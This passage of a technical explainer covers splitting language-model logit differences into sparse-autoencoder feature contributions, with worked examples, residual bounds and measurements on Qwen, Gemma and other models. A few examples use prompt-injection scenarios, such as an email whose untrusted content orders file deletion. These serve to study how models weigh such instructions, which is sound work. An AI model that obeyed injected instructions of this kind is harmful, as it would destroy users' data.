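| Feature 2 | −0.5 | −1.25 | 0.75 |
| Residual term | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Score | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |

Feature 2 has a coefficient of 2.5 in both texts. It appears to explain 0.75 of the difference only because the denominator changed. A reader of the last column would probably conclude, wrongly, that the feature differed between the texts.

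One remedy is to collect the effect of the denominators in a term of its own:

s − s′ = q · (h − h′)/σ + (q · h′)(1/σ − 1/σ′)

The first part splits into features as before. Feature 1 contributes 0.8, feature 2 nothing, the errors 0.6 and the change of scale the remaining 0.6. This split is easier to read, but it isn't the only one. Using σ′ in the first part instead gives 2.0 for feature 1, 1.5 for the errors and −1.5 for the change of scale. Averaging the two versions treats the texts symmetrically and gives 1.4, 1.05 and −0.45. All three splits are equally valid algebraically, so anyone reporting an attribution between texts with very different denominators should state which one they used.

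Alternatively, one can train the dictionary on the normalized state h/σ. The coefficients then already include the division by σ, the offset's contribution is the same on every text, and the difference between two texts is Σ (z_i − z_i′)(q · d_i) plus the change in the error's contribution. The denominator still matters, but its effect is now part of the coefficients and isn't visible separately.

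The problem doesn't arise if a linear classifier computes the score directly from feature values. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses such a readout, separate from the model's own output layer. The change in the readout's logit between an original input and a transformed version is exactly the sum of each feature's change times its weight, with no error term and no change of scale. The same formula gives what the readout's decision would be if selected features were returned to their original values. According to the paper, this calculation doesn't change the language model's activations or generated text.

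A difference that a person would describe as one change can also be spread over many features. Makelov and colleagues took pairs of prompts that differed in, for example, one name, and tried to bring one prompt's activation close to the other's by swapping a limited number of its features for features from the other. Their hand-built dictionary required one removal and one addition. With autoencoders trained on general web text, they often had to change 32 or more features before the edit had a statistically significant effect on the model's answer.

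### Where the dictionary sits

The derivation so far applies the dictionary to the final residual stream, where its terms cover the whole state. Many dictionaries are applied elsewhere. A dictionary on the output of a single attention layer or MLP splits only one summand of h, so its features divide up only that output's direct contribution to the score. In GPT-2 small, a dictionary on one attention layer leaves the embedding, the other 11 attention layers and all 12 MLPs as undivided terms. The sum is still exact as long as it includes them.

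A dictionary on an earlier residual stream covers everything written up to that point and nothing written afterwards. Let x_l be the stream after layer l. Then

s = (q · x_l)/σ + Σ_{k>l} q · (a_k + m_k)/σ + c_bias

where σ is still the denominator of the final state. Features of x_l split the first term only. Suppose that in the example the earlier stream was (4, 3) and the later layers added (3, −2). The first term is then −0.4 and the later layers contribute 1.4. A perfect dictionary at the earlier point would produce contributions adding up to −0.4, in favour of B, although the model favours A. The later layers computed their 1.4 partly from those same features, but the direct sum gives the features no credit for it.

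This limits what one can learn about logits from the dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there. They chose the residual stream because it took less compute than the larger MLP layer, and because they thought it would reduce problems from features that several layers represent jointly. These are good reasons when searching for features, but the middle layer is awkward for logit attribution because half the network's layers have yet to add their output.

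Developers can also build the split into the model. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* describes the company's own language model, whose internal state passes through about 33,000 concepts supervised by the developers, about 100,000 discovered during training, and a residual for whatever the concepts don't capture. According to the company's *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the model rebuilds its state as the sum of these parts, then applies a linear prediction head to the sum. Because the concepts are part of the computation, nobody has to fit a dictionary to the finished model.

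### Direct feature attribution

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, put their dictionaries inside the attention layers, just before the matrix that turns the heads' results into the layer's output. The vector at that point, y, is the results of all the heads placed end to end. Since the output matrix W_O is linear, each direction only has to pass through it on the way to the logits:

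c_i = z_i · q · (W_O d_i) / σ

The advantage of this position is that the heads are still separate. Each d_i consists of one slice per head, so a feature's contribution splits further into a share from each head. Kissane and colleagues trained one dictionary per layer rather than one per head because a feature can be spread over several heads. In GPT-2 small, the average number of active features ranged from 3 to 21 across layers.

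They then used the same algebra with a feature as the target instead of a logit. Before the ReLU, and leaving out the encoder's constant, the coefficient of feature i is u_i · y, where u_i is the feature's encoder weights. This is a dot product with a fixed direction, just like the score, with u_i in the place of q. It splits over the heads:

u_i · y = Σ_j u_{i,j} · y_j

Kissane and colleagues call this direct feature attribution. The attribution can also be traced back through an attention head. A head's result is a weighted average of vectors from earlier positions in the text, so if the attention weights are fixed at their recorded values, the result is a sum with one term per position. Each of those vectors is a linear function of a normalized residual stream. If that layer's normalization denominator is also fixed, a residual-stream dictionary splits each vector into contributions from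 features, an offset and an error. Nguyễn similarly treats a model's nonlinear activations as constants.

The researchers, for instance, started from an attention feature in an early layer of GPT-2 small that was active at "She" in the text "Amanda Heyman, professional photographer. She". The attribution led back to two features at the fragment "anda" in "Amanda". One is for names ending in "anda", and the other is most active on "Amanda" and promotes last names. One can then choose an attention feature further upstream and repeat the procedure. The tool they released follows only routes through attention, because the nonlinearity in an MLP prevents a linear split.

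This method has two limitations that do not apply to logits. First, the sum gives the value before the ReLU, so a feature with a negative total is off, even if some of its terms are large. Second, because the attention weights are held fixed, the result shows what a head copied from a position but not why it attended there. Explaining the attention requires splitting the attention score itself. A score is a product of two vectors, one from the attending position and one from the position it attends to. Each vector is a sum of features, so each term in the score comes from a pair of features. For one path between heads in the Mary-and-John task, Kissane and colleagues found that eight such pairs accounted for 62% of the variance in the scores over 100 prompts, while all terms involving a reconstruction error accounted for about 15%.

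### Reading features from weights alone

Because q · d_i doesn't depend on the input text, a researcher can compute it for every feature and every token in the vocabulary without running the model. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) uses these values to describe features. For one feature in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, the tokens with the highest values include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". This method describes what the feature promotes, whereas the usual method collects texts on which the feature is active and asks a language model to summarize them.

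Liu and Deng apply the model's final normalization to each feature's direction separately before multiplying by the unembedding. They acknowledge that this is an approximation, since the model divides all parts of the stream by the same denominator. A feature normalized alone gets the same score whether its coefficient is 0.1 or 100. In the two-dimensional example, features 1 and 2 would receive +1.41 and −1.41 instead of their true contributions of 0.8 and −0.5.

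This problem matters less for their purposes than it might seem. Both model families they studied, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, use RMSNorm, and dividing all of one feature's token scores by the same positive number cannot change the order of the tokens, so the list beginning with "freezer" stays the same. Comparisons of strength between features are less reliable, as are measures of how concentrated a feature's scores are. Liu and Deng compared the ranking of features with and without the normalization in 128 attention heads of Gemma-2-9B and found average rank correlations between about 0.88 and 0.99. That check used attention scores rather than logits, and neither ranking used denominators from real texts.

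Their results are also relevant to choosing a layer for the dictionary. They counted a feature as semantic if its top tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features in the first layers were semantic, while over half in the last layer were. Many early features instead had encoder weights that matched input tokens. In Gemma 2, which uses the same matrix for input and output, the share of semantic features was high in the early and late layers and lower in the middle.

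To test the scores, Liu and Deng removed semantic features one at a time, each on the text where it was most active, and measured the change in the logit of its top token. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across layers. In Gemma-2-9B it was 1.4 at layer 5 and 7.1 at layer 40. For other features with directions of similar length, removed on the same texts, the median was at most 0.13. The weights therefore identify features that affect a given token's logit, at least on the texts where those features are most active. But the later layers ran again after each removal, so the measured changes include those layers' response and cannot confirm the size of any single c_i.

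## Splitting the output weights into features

A score is the dot product of two vectors, so a sparse dictionary can also split the output direction and leave the hidden state whole. He and colleagues do this in *Sparse Readout Prism*. They train a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding matrix, where the previous section used hidden states. The autoencoder writes the row of token v as

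w_v = μ + Σ_i z_{v,i} u_i + e_v

Here μ is the average row, u_i is a direction in the dictionary, z_{v,i} says how much of that direction the row contains, and e_v is the reconstruction error. (Earlier sections used u_i for an autoencoder's encoder weights. In this section it is always a direction in the output dictionary.)

Here, a feature is something the rows of several tokens share. For example, one feature of Qwen3.5-2B is strongest in the rows for "defect", "flaw", "fault", "bug", and Chinese and Russian words for "defect".

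### From rows to scores

He and colleagues work with the original rows and apply the gain γ to the state. For a model with RMSNorm, let h̃ = γ ⊙ h / σ be the normalized state, so that token v's logit is w_v · h̃. Folding γ into the rows would give the same logits but change the distances between rows, so an autoencoder trained on the folded rows would learn a different dictionary.

A set of token weights α_v picks out the score to explain. For the difference between the logits of A and B, α_A is 1, α_B is −1 and all other weights are zero. Substituting the rebuilt rows gives

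s = (Σ_v α_v)(μ · h̃) + Σ_i (Σ_v α_v z_{v,i})(u_i · h̃) + (Σ_v α_v e_v) · h̃

The three parts are the base term c_0, the feature contributions c_i and the residual term r. In a logit difference the weights add up to zero, so the base term vanishes. Every row contains μ exactly once, and subtracting one row from another removes it. What remains is

c_i = (z_{A,i} − z_{B,i})(u_i · h̃)

r = (e_A − e_B) · h̃

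The base term is also zero when the score is the difference between the average logits of two groups of tokens. When the score is a single token's logit, the base term equals the average logit over the vocabulary.

The two-dimensional example from the previous section had h = (7, 1), σ = 5, w_A = (1, 0) and w_B = (0, 2). With a gain of one, h̃ = (1.4, 0.2). Suppose the average row is μ = (−0.5, −0.5), the dictionary's directions for features 1 and 2 are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each row may use only one of them. Subtracting μ from the rows gives (1.5, 0.5) for A and (0.5, 2.5) for B. We approximate the first as 1.5 times feature 1's direction and the second as 2.5 times feature 2's, which leaves errors e_A = (0, 0.5) and e_B = (0.5, 0).

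| Term | Logit of A | Logit of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base term | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | 2.1 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Residual term | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Total | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

### Training the dictionary

He and colleagues centre and scale the rows as described earlier. Without the scaling, long rows would dominate the squared error, and the dictionary would fit short rows poorly.

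The autoencoder uses the TopK design, which keeps only the k largest coefficients of each row. For Qwen3.5-2B, the main dictionary has 65,536 directions, 32 times the length of a row, and k is 256. A logit difference involves two rows, so it uses at most 512 features, under 1% of the dictionary. Covering 80% of the total absolute contribution takes a median of 76 features, so a chart of the six largest terms can leave out a good part of the sum.

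Most of the training objective is the row loss, the mean squared error between the prepared rows and their reconstructions. This isn't quite enough, because how much an error matters depends on the states that the model produces. In the toy example, the errors e_A and e_B have the same length, so the row loss would penalise them equally if the rows had equal lengths. But the state (1.4, 0.2) turns one into an error of 0.1 logits and the other into an error of 0.7.

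He and colleagues therefore add a logit loss. They collect normalized states from English text, find the token v* with the highest logit for each state, and penalise the squared relative error in that logit:

L_logit = average of [ (e_{v*} · h̃) / (w_{v*} · h̃) ]²

In a pilot on Qwen3.5-9B, raising the weight of this loss late in training reduced the errors in selected logits, and the dictionary still explained as much of the variance in the rows as before. The loss penalizes only the relative error in the top token's logit. A 5% error in a logit of 20 is an error of 1, which is enough to reverse a close comparison with another token.

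The text also influences which rows the autoencoder is trained on. Half of the sampling is uniform over the vocabulary, and the other half favours tokens that often appear among the model's top eight predictions on 2,000 English passages. So although the features are directions in the weights, training emphasises tokens that the model predicts in English. Fitting one dictionary took about 6 to 12 hours on a single Nvidia A40 GPU.

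### "Bug" in two contexts

In the first section's example, about a programmer who reproduced a crash, the features' contributions to "bug" exceeded those to "insect" by 20.43 logits. The software-related features include one for defects and flaws, one for crashes and one for debugging.

After "The child watched a tiny crawling", the model scores "bug" 7.7 above "error". The features supporting "bug" now concern mosquitoes, bees and other insects. All the features together contribute +6.2, and the residual term contributes +1.4, nearly a fifth of the difference. Part of the contrast between the two examples comes from their different competing tokens. To isolate the effect of context, He and colleagues also decomposed the score of "bug" alone in both contexts. Insect features contributed more in the insect context and software features more in the other, even though the row for "bug" and its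 coefficients were the same in both.

Without a dictionary, one can look up the rows that point most nearly along q, but these are mostly variants of the words themselves. For "bug" minus "insect", the closest rows are mostly other spellings, such as "Bug", "bugs" and "BUG". Rows such as "debug" and "glitch" come just below them, at roughly half the alignment of the leading ones. For "bug" minus "error", the top 30 rows are all variants of those two words, including their translations. The dictionary separates the senses from the spelling much more clearly, although three of the 11 features in the two plots for "bug" still respond to forms such as single capital letters.

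The feature names are a weaker part of the evidence. A language model drafted them from each feature's top tokens, and one researcher checked them. Of 99 labels in the paper's plots, he rated 85 as readable, but only 66 both named a relevant group of tokens and had a contribution with the expected sign. GPT-5.6 Sol also classified the features as coherent, mixed or a matter of token form, without seeing the labels or contributions. Its majority classification matched the researcher's for 82% of the features.

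In another example, the trusted task is to summarize an email, but the email's untrusted content tells the model to delete files. Qwen3.5-2B's logit for "delete" is 4.00 higher than its logit for "summarize". Three deletion features, whose top tokens are all forms of "delete", contribute 2.94, 1.70 and 1.61 towards "delete". The largest features towards "summarize" contribute slightly under one logit each. Looking only at the largest deletion feature would miss more than half of the three features' combined contribution.

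### Splitting by layer and feature at once

Because no encoder runs on the hidden state, the output features combine easily with direct logit attribution. Let h̃_j be the part of the normalized state that layer j wrote, with σ fixed at its recorded value. Each feature's contribution then splits over the layers:

c_{j,i} = (z_{A,i} − z_{B,i})(u_i · h̃_j)

r_j = (e_A − e_B) · h̃_j

This gives a table of layers by features. Adding up one layer's entries, including its residual term, gives that layer's ordinary direct attribution, and adding up one feature's entries gives c_i. In the toy example, suppose the final layer wrote (0.4, 0.8) of the normalized state and everything before it wrote (1.0, −0.6):

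| Term | Earlier layers | Final layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Feature 2 | 1.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Residual term | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Total | 2.2 | −1.2 | 1.0 |

Feature 2 has the largest single entry in the table but a small value in the last column, because the earlier layers and the final layer contribute to it with opposite signs.

He and colleagues found a similar cancellation within one layer of Qwen3.5-2B. Their prompt was "The source has not been checked yet. The appropriate next action is to", and the score, the logit of "verify" minus that of "assume", was +4.31. Ordinary direct attribution gives the final layer only +0.7 of this, which makes the layer look almost neutral between the two words. Splitting the layer's contribution by feature shows +3.5 from features for verifying and checking, and about −2.8 from everything else, including features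 for "assume" and related verbs.

The +0.7 depends only on the model's weights and the layer's output, while the +3.5 also depends on how this dictionary divides the rows. The terms for all layers added up to 0.04 more than the exact score, a gap that could come from rounding in a 16-bit format. The residual term contributes +0.09 to the total.

A split by layer alone shows where support for a token enters. Nguyễn found that when gemma-2b completes "The capital city of France is", the attention part of layer 15 favours "Paris" over eight other capitals. Much of this support comes from the token "France" through one head. Output features can also show which aspect of "Paris" a vector matches. In Ministral-3-8B, He and colleagues applied the logit lens to a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. At the layer where "Paris" first became the top token, features for France and major cities supported it.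 At a later layer, a feature for the spelling "par" was prominent.

The rows of other words also combine several recognisable parts. In Ministral, a feature for the matching country ranks in the top four for 17 of 19 city names. The row for "Wednesday" contains a feature for weekday names and another for the number three. This pattern is less regular than the one for cities and holds for 12 of the 19 weekdays and months. The rows for Monday and for October to December contain no such number feature.

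### How the two routes differ

| | Hidden-state dictionary | Output-weight dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| What is sparse | The features active on one text | The features in one token's row |
| Fixed for a token pair | q · d_i | z_{A,i} − z_{B,i} |
| Changes with the text | z_i / σ | u_i · h̃ |
| Reconstruction error | One vector e per text | One vector e_v per token |
| Residual term | (q · e) / σ | (e_A − e_B) · h̃ |
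| Usual clue to a feature's meaning | Texts on which it is active | Tokens whose rows contain it |

A hidden-state dictionary gives each text one short list of active features that applies to every pair of tokens, whereas an output dictionary gives each pair of tokens one list that applies to every text. For example, the logit of "bug" minus the logit of "insect" involves the same features in a story about beetles as in a software manual, but with different contributions. Those contributions are rarely exactly zero, because a hidden state is rarely exactly perpendicular to a feature's direction.

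An output feature's contribution can also change sign from text to text, since u_i · h̃ can be negative, whereas a hidden-state feature that lowers A's logit relative to B's does so whenever it is active. A negative contribution from a feature that "bug" has and "insect" lacks means that the state points away from that feature's direction.

A large contribution from the defect feature shows that the hidden state is aligned with something the rows for "defect" and "flaw" share. It leaves open whether the model represents software defects as a distinct feature. A hidden-state feature may represent something important in the text and still contribute nothing to the score, if its direction is at a right angle to q. An output dictionary can show which properties of the candidate words the state is aligned with, and a hidden-state dictionary can show which properties of the text lead to that alignment.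 If both vectors are split, each contribution belongs to a pair of features, one from each dictionary, so the number of terms grows with the number of pairs.

The two kinds of dictionary also spread their errors differently. When a hidden-state dictionary rebuilds one state badly, the error can affect every score on that text, but it doesn't carry over to the next text. An output dictionary has a fixed error vector for each token's row, so the error for "insect" enters every comparison that involves "insect", on every text. One can compute all of these error vectors once, before running the model.

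An output dictionary belongs to the unembedding, so it can also split the scores of any vector multiplied by the unembedding, including states from intermediate layers. He and colleagues used this to study the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that transforms an intermediate state with a map fitted on a collection of texts. On a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, they applied two lenses to the same state in Qwen3.5-9B. The lens fitted on English texts gave "London", and the lens fitted on Chinese texts gave the Chinese word for London. The same output feature contributed most to both results. Where the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on the top token, they shared the largest feature in 44% of cases on Qwen and in 60–61% on Ministral.

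### Tests of small groups of features

Examples such as "bug" could be unrepresentative. For a more systematic test, He and colleagues used CoarseWSD-20, a collection of sentences that each contain one of 20 ambiguous words, labelled with its intended sense. They put each sentence into a fixed template, computed the logit of the ambiguous word at the end of the prompt and split it into feature contributions. For each sense, they used training sentences to select the eight features whose average contributions differed most between that sense and the others. They then assigned each new sentence to the sense whose eight features had the largest total contribution.

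| Balanced accuracy (%) | Eight features for each sense | Same, with shuffled labels | All contributions | Whole normalized state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 89.9 | 40.8 | 94.7 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92.3 | 40.7 | 97.0 | 97.1 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 79.8 | 42.2 | 89.2 | 92.0 |

R1-Llama-8B is a Llama model distilled for reasoning. Its figures cover only the 13 words that are single tokens in its vocabulary. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for each sense, so a frequent sense can't dominate the result.

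The row for a word is the same in every sentence, so all the information about the word's sense comes from the state, and the last column shows that the state contains plenty of it. The test also shows that much of this information survives in a handful of contributions to one word's score, selected without using the features' names. The control with shuffled labels rules out that the selection merely fits noise, but it doesn't show that this dictionary's directions suit the task better than another dictionary's would. The ambiguous word was usually not a serious candidate for the next token, so the contributions often explain the score of a word that the model was very unlikely to produce. The word's median rank was 10 on Qwen3.5-9B, 174 on Qwen3.5-2B and 1,131 on R1-Llama-8B.

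A companion paper, *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), tests small groups of features on grammar and follows the unembedding matrix through training. It fits one dictionary to the matrix rows from 32 saved versions of a model, so that a feature keeps its identity while its direction changes. Changes in the unembedding alone can affect a score. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", a state from early in Pythia-1B's training favours "is" when scored with the unembedding rows from that time, but "are" when scored with the final rows.

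They decomposed such scores, computed from early states and the final rows, and picked the eight features with the largest average contributions on half of the sentences. On the other half, the rebuilt rows favored the correct verb form 90.0% of the time. Accuracy fell to 48.7%, about chance, without the eight features and rose to 93.8% with only those eight. Removing eight comparable random features instead gave 93.1%. So a few terms of the sum account for the choice between singular and plural here. However, the model never computed these scores, which combine states from early in training with output weights from the end. Accuracy also measures only the sign of a difference, which is easier to preserve than its size.

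### Retraining the dictionary

An autoencoder's weights start out random, and a different random seed can produce a different dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this for dictionaries of activations. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order and matched their features one to one. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. TopK autoencoders, the type that He and colleagues use, depended more on the seed than those with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty. Many features that appeared in only one run were still easy to interpret, so a convincing label is no evidence that a feature would appear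 in another run.

He and colleagues did the same for output weights. They trained dictionaries of two sizes on Qwen3.5-2B, using three different seeds for each size, and compared them on 63 logit differences. For each dictionary and each side of a difference, they pooled the top tokens of the features that most favoured that side.

Some of the structure recurs across dictionaries. When two dictionaries agreed on a token, the third also found it 72–75% of the time, compared with 43–49% for a simple method based on neighbouring rows. But tokens that two dictionaries agree on are presumably the easiest to find again. The complete token groups from two dictionaries shared only 21–24% of their combined tokens. An older dictionary with different preprocessing recovered just 36% of the tokens that at least two of the new ones had found.

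Individual directions agree less well between runs. A direction and its closest counterpart in another run typically had a cosine similarity of 0.31–0.34 for the larger dictionaries and 0.52–0.55 for the smaller ones. The projections of hidden states onto matched directions had correlations between 0.53 and 0.66. These projections are the text-dependent factor in c_i. The tokens of one feature are often spread over several features in the other run, and up to three features together recovered a median of 83–90% of a feature's top tokens.

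*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this kind of result. The study trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the activations of one GPT-2 layer. Many features reappeared in nearly every run. A smaller group reappeared in almost none, but together the features in that group covered much the same subspace each time. Gerasimov and colleagues think different runs find different axes for the same subspace. That subspace is fairly large, with an effective dimension around 60% of the full space. The study looked at activations, so applying its explanation to output weights is an extrapolation.

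In the toy example, we can replace the direction (1, 0) with the pair (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), and give row A 0.9375 of each, without changing the rebuilt row. Feature 1's contribution of +2.1 then splits into +1.16 and +0.94, while feature 2's contribution and the residual term stay the same. On a second text with h̃ = (0.2, 1.4), feature 1 contributes +0.3 under the old dictionary, and its two replacements contribute +0.94 and −0.64 under the new one. A single weak influence in favour of A has become two stronger ones that mostly cancel. The residual term is the same for both dictionaries on every text, so we can't use it to choose between them.

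In this example, the pair's summed contribution equals the old contribution on both texts. The sums also match whenever two groups of features rebuild the same part of a row. This is a reason to report contributions by group, as He and colleagues do in several plots by merging features with similar top tokens. The three deletion features could be grouped too. It is uncertain how much grouping helps in practice, because their retraining study compared the groups' tokens and not their contributions in logits. The direct check on a figure like the +3.5 from verification features would be to repeat the attribution with dictionaries from several seeds and report the range.

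## How the size of the residual limits the explanation

The base term and the features add up to s − r, so a list of features explains s − r and not s. We can compute r exactly for any score, including its sign, but we can't tell from its value what r consists of. It could be one strong feature that the dictionary lacks, many weak ones, or wrong coefficients on features that the dictionary has.

### Sign and ranking

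Dividing by the score shows when the features favour the right token:

(s − r) / s = 1 − r/s

If the residual r and the score s have opposite signs, the sum of the feature contributions overshoots s. If they have the same sign and r is smaller in magnitude, the sum falls short of s. If they have the same sign and r is larger, the sum has the wrong sign and points to the wrong token. The sign is therefore always right when the relative residual |r|/|s| is below 1, and can be right or wrong when it is above 1.

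He and colleagues give several examples from Qwen3.5-2B, including these three:

| Logit difference | Exact score | Sum of features | Residual term | Relative residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ask" minus "run" | +4.13 | +4.57 | −0.45 | 11% |
| "Unknown" minus "Alice" | +9.38 | +8.05 | +1.32 | 14% |
| "ignore" minus "delete" | −2.12 | −0.91 | −1.21 | 57% |

In the last prompt, an untrusted message says to delete files, and the model has to complete "The untrusted instruction should be". The features' total contribution has the right sign in all three cases. The second and third residuals are about the same size, but the second is a seventh of its score and the third is more than half of its score. In the third case, the features account for only 0.91 of the 2.12-logit lead for "delete".

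The residual also limits what we can say about the order of the features. If all of r came from a single feature missing from the dictionary, that feature would rank above every listed feature whose contribution is smaller in magnitude than r. Two listed features can also change places if some of the error belongs to one of them. In the earlier example with "summarize" and "delete", two of the deletion features contribute −1.70 and −1.61, and r is +0.12. Adding r to the first contribution would change it to −1.58 and put it behind the second.

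A small r gives less assurance than these conditions suggest, because r is usually a sum whose terms can cancel. Two missing features that contribute +3.0 and −2.9 leave a residual of only 0.1, although either might outrank every listed feature. An error perpendicular to q also leaves r unchanged. In the two-dimensional example, where q = (1, −2) and σ = 5, an error of (2, 1) would be twice as long as the actual error but add nothing to the score. The same error would add a full logit for another pair of tokens whose output direction is (2, 1). So a small residual on one comparison is no evidence that the dictionary has captured the rest of the state.

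### From the error vector to the residual term

For a hidden-state dictionary, r = (q · e)/σ. A dot product can't be larger than the product of the two lengths, so

|r| ≤ ‖q‖ ‖e‖ / σ

The two sides are equal when e is parallel to q. This happens in the two-dimensional example, where e accounts for 2.5% of the state's squared length and half the score.

If we leave out the constants from biases, dividing by the score gives

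|r| / |s| = (‖e‖ / ‖h‖) · |cos(q, e)| / |cos(q, h)|

In the example this is 0.158 · 1/0.316 = 0.5. The last factor can be large because an output direction involves only two tokens, and most of a hidden state may be unrelated to it. The state is then nearly perpendicular to q, so an error that is short compared with the state can still be large compared with the score.

In a real model the bound is very pessimistic. Suppose that e points in a random direction in n dimensions. Its squared cosines with n perpendicular axes add up to one, so by symmetry each of them averages 1/n. The typical residual is then smaller than the bound by a factor of √n:

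typical |r| ≈ ‖q‖ ‖e‖ / (σ√n)

With RMSNorm, σ equals ‖h‖/√n apart from ε, so the typical residual is ‖q‖ · ‖e‖/‖h‖. The largest possible residual is √n times that, or about 45 times in Qwen3.5-2B, whose vectors have 2,048 coordinates. If the output direction has length 1 and the error's squared length is 2.5% of ‖h‖², the residual could reach 7.2 logits, but a random error would typically produce about 0.16.

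Reconstruction errors don't have to be random, so it is safer to compute r for each score than to estimate it from the length of e. The next section covers what the errors contain.

For an output dictionary, the corresponding bound is |r| ≤ ‖e_A − e_B‖ ‖h̃‖. This helps explain why similar words can be difficult to compare. The rows for two colours probably share many features, which cancel in the logit difference, but the errors in the two rows cancel only if they are the same.

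### Measurements on six models

He and colleagues measured the residual for 8,009 logit differences on six models, about 1,350 for each. They took 500 passages of ordinary web text and compared the top token's logit with the runner-up's and with the vocabulary average. The other 350 or so comparisons per model came from controlled prompts, where they chose the two answers in advance. They also rebuilt the same scores with simpler methods:

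| Method | Median relative residual | Mean absolute residual (logits) | 95th percentile (logits) | Correct sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse dictionary | 10.1% | 0.69 | 2.34 | 92.6% |
| Neighbouring rows | 28.9% | 1.97 | 5.88 | 85.8% |
| Cluster centres | 36.4% | 2.62 | 7.34 | 83.9% |
| 256 principal components | 75.4% | 5.74 | 15.69 | 77.8% |

The second method fits each output direction as a weighted combination of nearby unembedding rows. The third uses the centres of clusters of rows as its dictionary, and the fourth uses the 256 perpendicular directions along which the rows vary most.

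The sparse dictionary does best on every measure, but its residuals are not negligible. A residual of 0.69 logits changes the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities by a factor of two. One in twenty residuals changes it by a factor of more than ten, and the largest is 10.4 logits. These figures pool models whose logits have different scales, and the mean residual ranges from 0.43 logits on one model to 1.22 on another.

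Checking only the sign is a lenient test. With principal components, the sign is right 78% of the time even though the typical residual is three quarters of the score. A stricter measure, which He and colleagues call coverage, is the share of comparisons with a relative residual below 50%, which guarantees the correct sign. Coverage for the sparse dictionary is 76.5% overall and between 72% and 81% on individual models.

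A control confirms that the dictionary has learned something about particular tokens. Shuffling the coefficients among the rows while keeping the directions reduced coverage on the Qwen and Gemma models from 67–78% to 8–10%, and the sign was then right about half the time.

### Which comparisons are hard

The median of 10.1% depends on the mix of comparisons. More than a third of them set the top token against the vocabulary average, which is the easiest kind. He and colleagues separated the kinds in another test, on 301 handwritten prompts and five Qwen and Gemma models:

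| Top token compared with | Correct sign | Median adjusted relative residual |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary average | 100% | 2.0% |
| A sampled lower-ranked token | 99.3% | 11.3% |
| Fifth-ranked token | 94.0% | 21.5% |
| Runner-up | 82.4% | 34.2% |

The adjusted figure is the residual divided by the size of the score plus 0.5 logits, which gives scores near zero less influence. For example, a residual of 0.3 on a score of 0.1 is 300% of the score but 50% after the adjustment. This makes the runner-up figures look better than an ordinary relative residual would.

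Comparisons with the runner-up have the lowest sign agreement in the test. On the controlled prompts, the median residual was slightly larger, at 36.9%, when the two tokens were a current value and an outdated one, and the sign was correct for 86.1% of these comparisons. In one such prompt, a password was blue and is now red, and the question is what the current password is.

The same dictionary can leave a small relative residual for each of two logits but a large one for their difference. Suppose that tokens A and B have logits of 20 and 19, with residuals of +0.4 and −0.4. The relative residual of each logit is only about 2%. The difference between the logits is 1 and its residual is 0.8, so the relative residual is 80% and the features account for only 0.2. The relative residual of a single logit is therefore the wrong number to report when explaining why A scored higher than B.

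The main reason for these differences is the size of the score. When He and colleagues sorted the 8,009 comparisons into four groups by the size of the exact difference, coverage rose from 23% for near ties to 97% for the largest differences. The mean absolute residual stayed between 0.64 and 0.71 logits. With a residual of about 0.7, a score has to exceed 1.4 before the relative residual drops below 50%. The method based on neighbouring rows covered only 5.7% of the near ties.

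Near ties are common in ordinary text. On 10,000 web passages for each Qwen model tested, the features kept the order of the top two tokens, with a relative residual below 50%, in only 63–67% of cases. This rose to 84–96% where the top token led by at least two logits. Across all the passages, if we use the features to explain why the model preferred its top token to the next best one, the explanation is off by at least half the lead in about a third of cases.

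Coverage also varies with subject matter. On Qwen3.5-2B, the dictionary covered all 50 comparisons from a benchmark about contracts but only 60% of those from a benchmark about insecure code, where the median relative residual was 39%.

### Why variance explained is a poor guide

Papers on sparse autoencoders usually report the fraction of variance in the original vectors that the reconstructions explain. This figure averages squared errors over all directions and vectors, but a logit depends on one direction and one state. The fraction can therefore be high even when the error in a particular logit is large.

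He and colleagues tested this by replacing the whole unembedding matrix with its reconstruction and checking whether the top token stayed the same on held-out states. The larger dictionaries in this table have twice as many directions as the smaller one, and use 256 of them per row instead of 128:

| Model | Dictionary | Row variance explained | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | Smaller | 71.4% | 62.3% |
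| Gemma-4-E2B | Larger | 83.4% | 33.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Larger | 82.7% | 73.6% |
| R1-Llama-8B | Larger | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Larger | 88.8% | 90.4% |

On Gemma-4-E2B, the dictionary that explains more of the variance preserves the top token about half as often as the other. R1-Llama-8B and Ministral have the same variance explained, but their top-token agreement differs by 15 percentage points. This may be because a single badly reconstructed row can give its token too high a logit and displace the top token, while hardly affecting the average over the vocabulary.

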